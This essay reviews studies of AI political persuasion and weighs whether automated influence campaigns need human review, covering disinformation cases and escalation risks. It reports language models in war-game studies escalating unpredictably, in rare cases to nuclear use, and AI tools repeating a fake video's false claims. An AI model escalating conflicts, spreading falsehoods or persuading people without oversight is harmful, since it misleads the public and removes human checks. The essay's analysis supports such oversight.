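*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group.

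Reading a 200-word argument written by a model shifted people's views by about 7 points, and talking with the same model shifted them 41% to 52% further. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Giving it information about the person added less than half a point on average, which suggests that personal targeting matters less than many people fear.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. The researchers were mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and 43 of them later returned for coaching against the AI that had beaten them. The best performers could win £1,000.

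| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking with AI raised donations by 21 pence and talking with a professional canvasser raised them by about 7 pence.

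The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at roughly human length and speed. It normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers attribute the lead to the amount of information it gave, because the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12.

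The experiment gives a rough idea of how much persuasion an operator would lose by approving each reply. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need about 75 seconds to read a 294-word reply, close to the experiment's delay. Slowing and shortening the replies together reduced the AI's effect of roughly 14 points by 4.2. A reviewer would slow the replies but wouldn't have to shorten them, so the loss might well be smaller. The delay didn't drive people away either, since the slow conversations lasted almost as many turns as the fast ones. But the participants were being paid, and strangers on social media might not wait.

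Checking a reply takes much longer than reading it. At one minute per claim, a reviewer would need over half an hour to check a conversation with 37 claims. The audience can't be relied on to check instead, because the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

Efforts to make a model more persuasive can make it less accurate, even though false claims don't persuade better than true ones. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling one version of GPT-4o to use more facts cut the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. But telling another model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive. An operator might therefore be able to remove false claims without losing much persuasion, if enough true ones remain.

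The effects also fade. In 2025, about 40% of the immediate change remained after a month. When the researchers in the 2026 study questioned 2,782 people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The fundraising conversations had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate four and a half months later. An operator that wins one exchange because its software answers faster may therefore have lost most of the effect by the next election.

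### From a paid conversation to an audience

People in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid, and conversations in the first 2026 experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A campaign has to get that much attention from people who are doing something else. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), a researcher at Oxford says persuading people is the easy part and getting their attention is the difficult part.

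Suppose a campaign aims at 100,000 people. If 10,000 of them read a short message that moves them by 7 points, the average opinion of all 100,000 moves by 0.7 points. If 1,000 finish a long conversation that moves them by 13 points, the average moves by 0.13 points. The numbers of readers are invented, but the example shows how a campaign can lose more by reaching fewer people than it gains by persuading each of them more.

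Cost estimates support the same conclusion. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the expense of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful, but much smaller than the difference in cost between a chatbot and a canvasser.

Recent analysts are cautious about inferring from laboratory results that AI can shift public opinion. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but writes that questions remain about whether these campaigns influence public opinion. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI's lead over professionals probably does not extend outside the lab, and adds that people understand AI's persuasive abilities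 much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

An operator may want to spread doubt rather than any particular belief. The Cipher Brief's *The Last Undefended Perimeter* describes more than a thousand Russian AI-generated videos that the security company Sensity AI documented in April 2026. Separate sets were aimed at Ukrainian soldiers, Ukrainian civilians and Western audiences. According to the article, the goal was "information chaos", in which people see so many fakes that they start to doubt genuine evidence, including evidence of war crimes.

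If an operator wants to confuse people, persuasion experiments measure the wrong thing, and the operator has little reason to review its messages, since a contradictory or clumsy fake may serve it just as well. But a health department, or an army that wants civilians to believe an air raid warning, would defeat its own purpose by adding to the confusion. It can't match such a rival by copying its speed because, unlike the rival, it needs people to believe its messages.

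### When does the first account win?

Racing rivals would be easier to justify if the first account of an event kept a lasting advantage. The Cipher Brief's *Iran Is Building the Disinformation Architecture of the Future Right Now* lists "first-mover advantage" as part of Iran's approach, but that describes Iran's method without showing that the advantage lasts.

A 1959 experiment by the psychologists Norman Miller and Donald Campbell suggests that timing matters more than order. They gave people the two sides of a court case. When people received one side right after the other and gave their opinions a week later, the first side had the advantage. When the two sides came a week apart and people gave their opinions straight after the second, the second had the advantage. So an operator that responds a week after its rival can still do better if the audience decides soon afterwards. But everyone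 in the experiment received both sides, whereas many people who see a rumour never see the reply.

The continued influence effect gives the first account a further advantage, but research on it compares a claim with its retraction, not two rival accounts that arrive a few hours apart. A first account should matter most when people act before they hear another one and can't undo the action.

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, someone released a video, probably made with AI, that falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims. Anyone who believed the video and voted that day could not change their ballot after a correction.

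But the makers of the video didn't have to work fast. The date was public well in advance, so they could have spent a month reviewing every frame and still released it on the same morning. Only Talarico's campaign had to respond quickly. Operators often know when an event such as an election or the start of flu season is coming, and can do the slow work beforehand. The case for skipping review is stronger when an event takes everyone by surprise, but that is also when the operator knows least about whether its message is true.

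### What hurrying can cost

A campaign that publishes something false or abusive can lose the trust its other messages depend on. In 2018 the US State Department's Global Engagement Center launched the Iran Disinformation Project to expose false Iranian messages. PolitiFact's *How Iran conducts influence operations* reports that the government shelved the project in 2019, after its official Twitter account began targeting and trolling journalists, activists and academics. This happened years before AI agents could run accounts. It shows how a few bad posts can end a legitimate project, and software posting without review could produce that many in a minute.

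Civilians and allies can suffer as well. State Department officials had time to object to the campaign against Chinese vaccines in the Philippines, a US treaty ally, though they failed to stop it. A system that chose a theme and published within minutes would leave no time for anyone outside the command to do so.

Speed also makes it harder to keep messages away from the operator's own public. Even under Yayboke's ban on domestic use, software that sends more messages to whoever responds may start targeting people at home once posts are shared across the border. A person who saw that half of the replies came from Ohio would know to stop sending the messages.

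### Could automated campaigns escalate a conflict?

The defence analyst Paul Scharre has warned of a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons on opposing sides react to each other before commanders can intervene. He compares it with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive US share prices down steeply within minutes, before they mostly recovered.

Two automated campaigns could also react to each other. Suppose each side answers every rival post with an average of 1.2 posts of its own. Each wave of replies is 20% larger than the one before, and after 50 waves a single post has led to a wave of about 9,100 posts. If each wave takes one minute, this growth takes less than an hour. If someone has to approve each wave and takes 30 minutes to do it, the same growth takes more than a day, and the reviewer would probably notice it. One side can stop the escalation without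 the other's agreement. If it never publishes more than 100 posts an hour, the rival's replies to it can't exceed about 120 an hour.

But the comparison with shares and weapons is weak in an important respect, because a trade changes a price and a missile destroys its target whether or not anyone is watching, while a flood of posts is dangerous only if it leads people to act. For example, a crowd might attack an embassy, or a minister might take a forged order for a real one. People can still check a report before they respond to it, although in a crisis they may feel that they have no time.

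Language-model war games are also weak evidence about influence campaigns. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) let language models run eight imaginary nations. All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. But the models chose a nation's actions, including attacks, whereas campaign software chooses posts. Newer models might also behave differently, and small changes in a prompt can greatly alter the results.

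Deceiving the people in charge seems more likely to start a war than an argument between bots. In *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, Tucker (2026) reports a US special operations leader's warning that such deception could lead to war. Officials said that the information environment was already less transparent than in the past and that AI would make it worse. An operator who uses unreviewed software during a crisis risks adding to that confusion, and a message meant for the public may reach a general who believes it.

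### Which tasks can do with less review?

The Cipher Brief's essay suggests asking two useful questions about an action: whether people can reverse it and whether its effects will stay contained. Its example of a good candidate for autonomy is repairing a flaw in an isolated computer system. For most public messages, the answer to both questions is no, because readers remember them and pass them on. The essay's reasoning therefore gives little support to unreviewed influence campaigns, though it does support speed in some of the work around them.

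| Task | What happens if the software is wrong | Case for less review |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging possible false claims for staff | Staff waste time or miss a claim | Strong |
| Pausing the operator's own campaign | A useful message goes out late | Strong |
| Sending a warning that staff wrote and approved in advance | People receive it at the wrong time or place | Fairly strong in an emergency |
| Answering questions from a list of approved facts | One person at a time gets a wrong answer | Moderate, if staff check samples |
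| Removing suspected fake accounts | A real person loses their account | Weak without a quick appeal |
| Making new claims or posing as someone | Nobody has checked a claim that others may repeat | Weak |
| Addressing leaders or troops in a crisis | Armed people may act on a mistake | Very weak |

Defence against propaganda can involve tasks from both ends of this table. CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars* studies Iranian narratives on the social network Bluesky and recommends using agentic AI to "systemically detect and dismantle propaganda networks". Detection suits software because there are too many posts for people to read, and a person can still reject a false alarm. Dismantling a network has consequences for its members. The 19 core accounts in the study were deeply embedded in 15 Bluesky communities, where ordinary users may share some of the same opinions. PolitiFact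 also notes that many accounts spreading misinformation about the war had no known link to Iran. Software that judged accounts by what they said could silence Americans who simply opposed the war.

The health department could apply the same distinction if a rumour spread that a batch of vaccine was contaminated. Software could find the rumour within minutes and pause any reminder that mentioned the batch. It could also send residents a message that staff had approved months earlier, saying that the department was checking and when it would report back. A person would still have to call the laboratory and judge whether the batch was safe.
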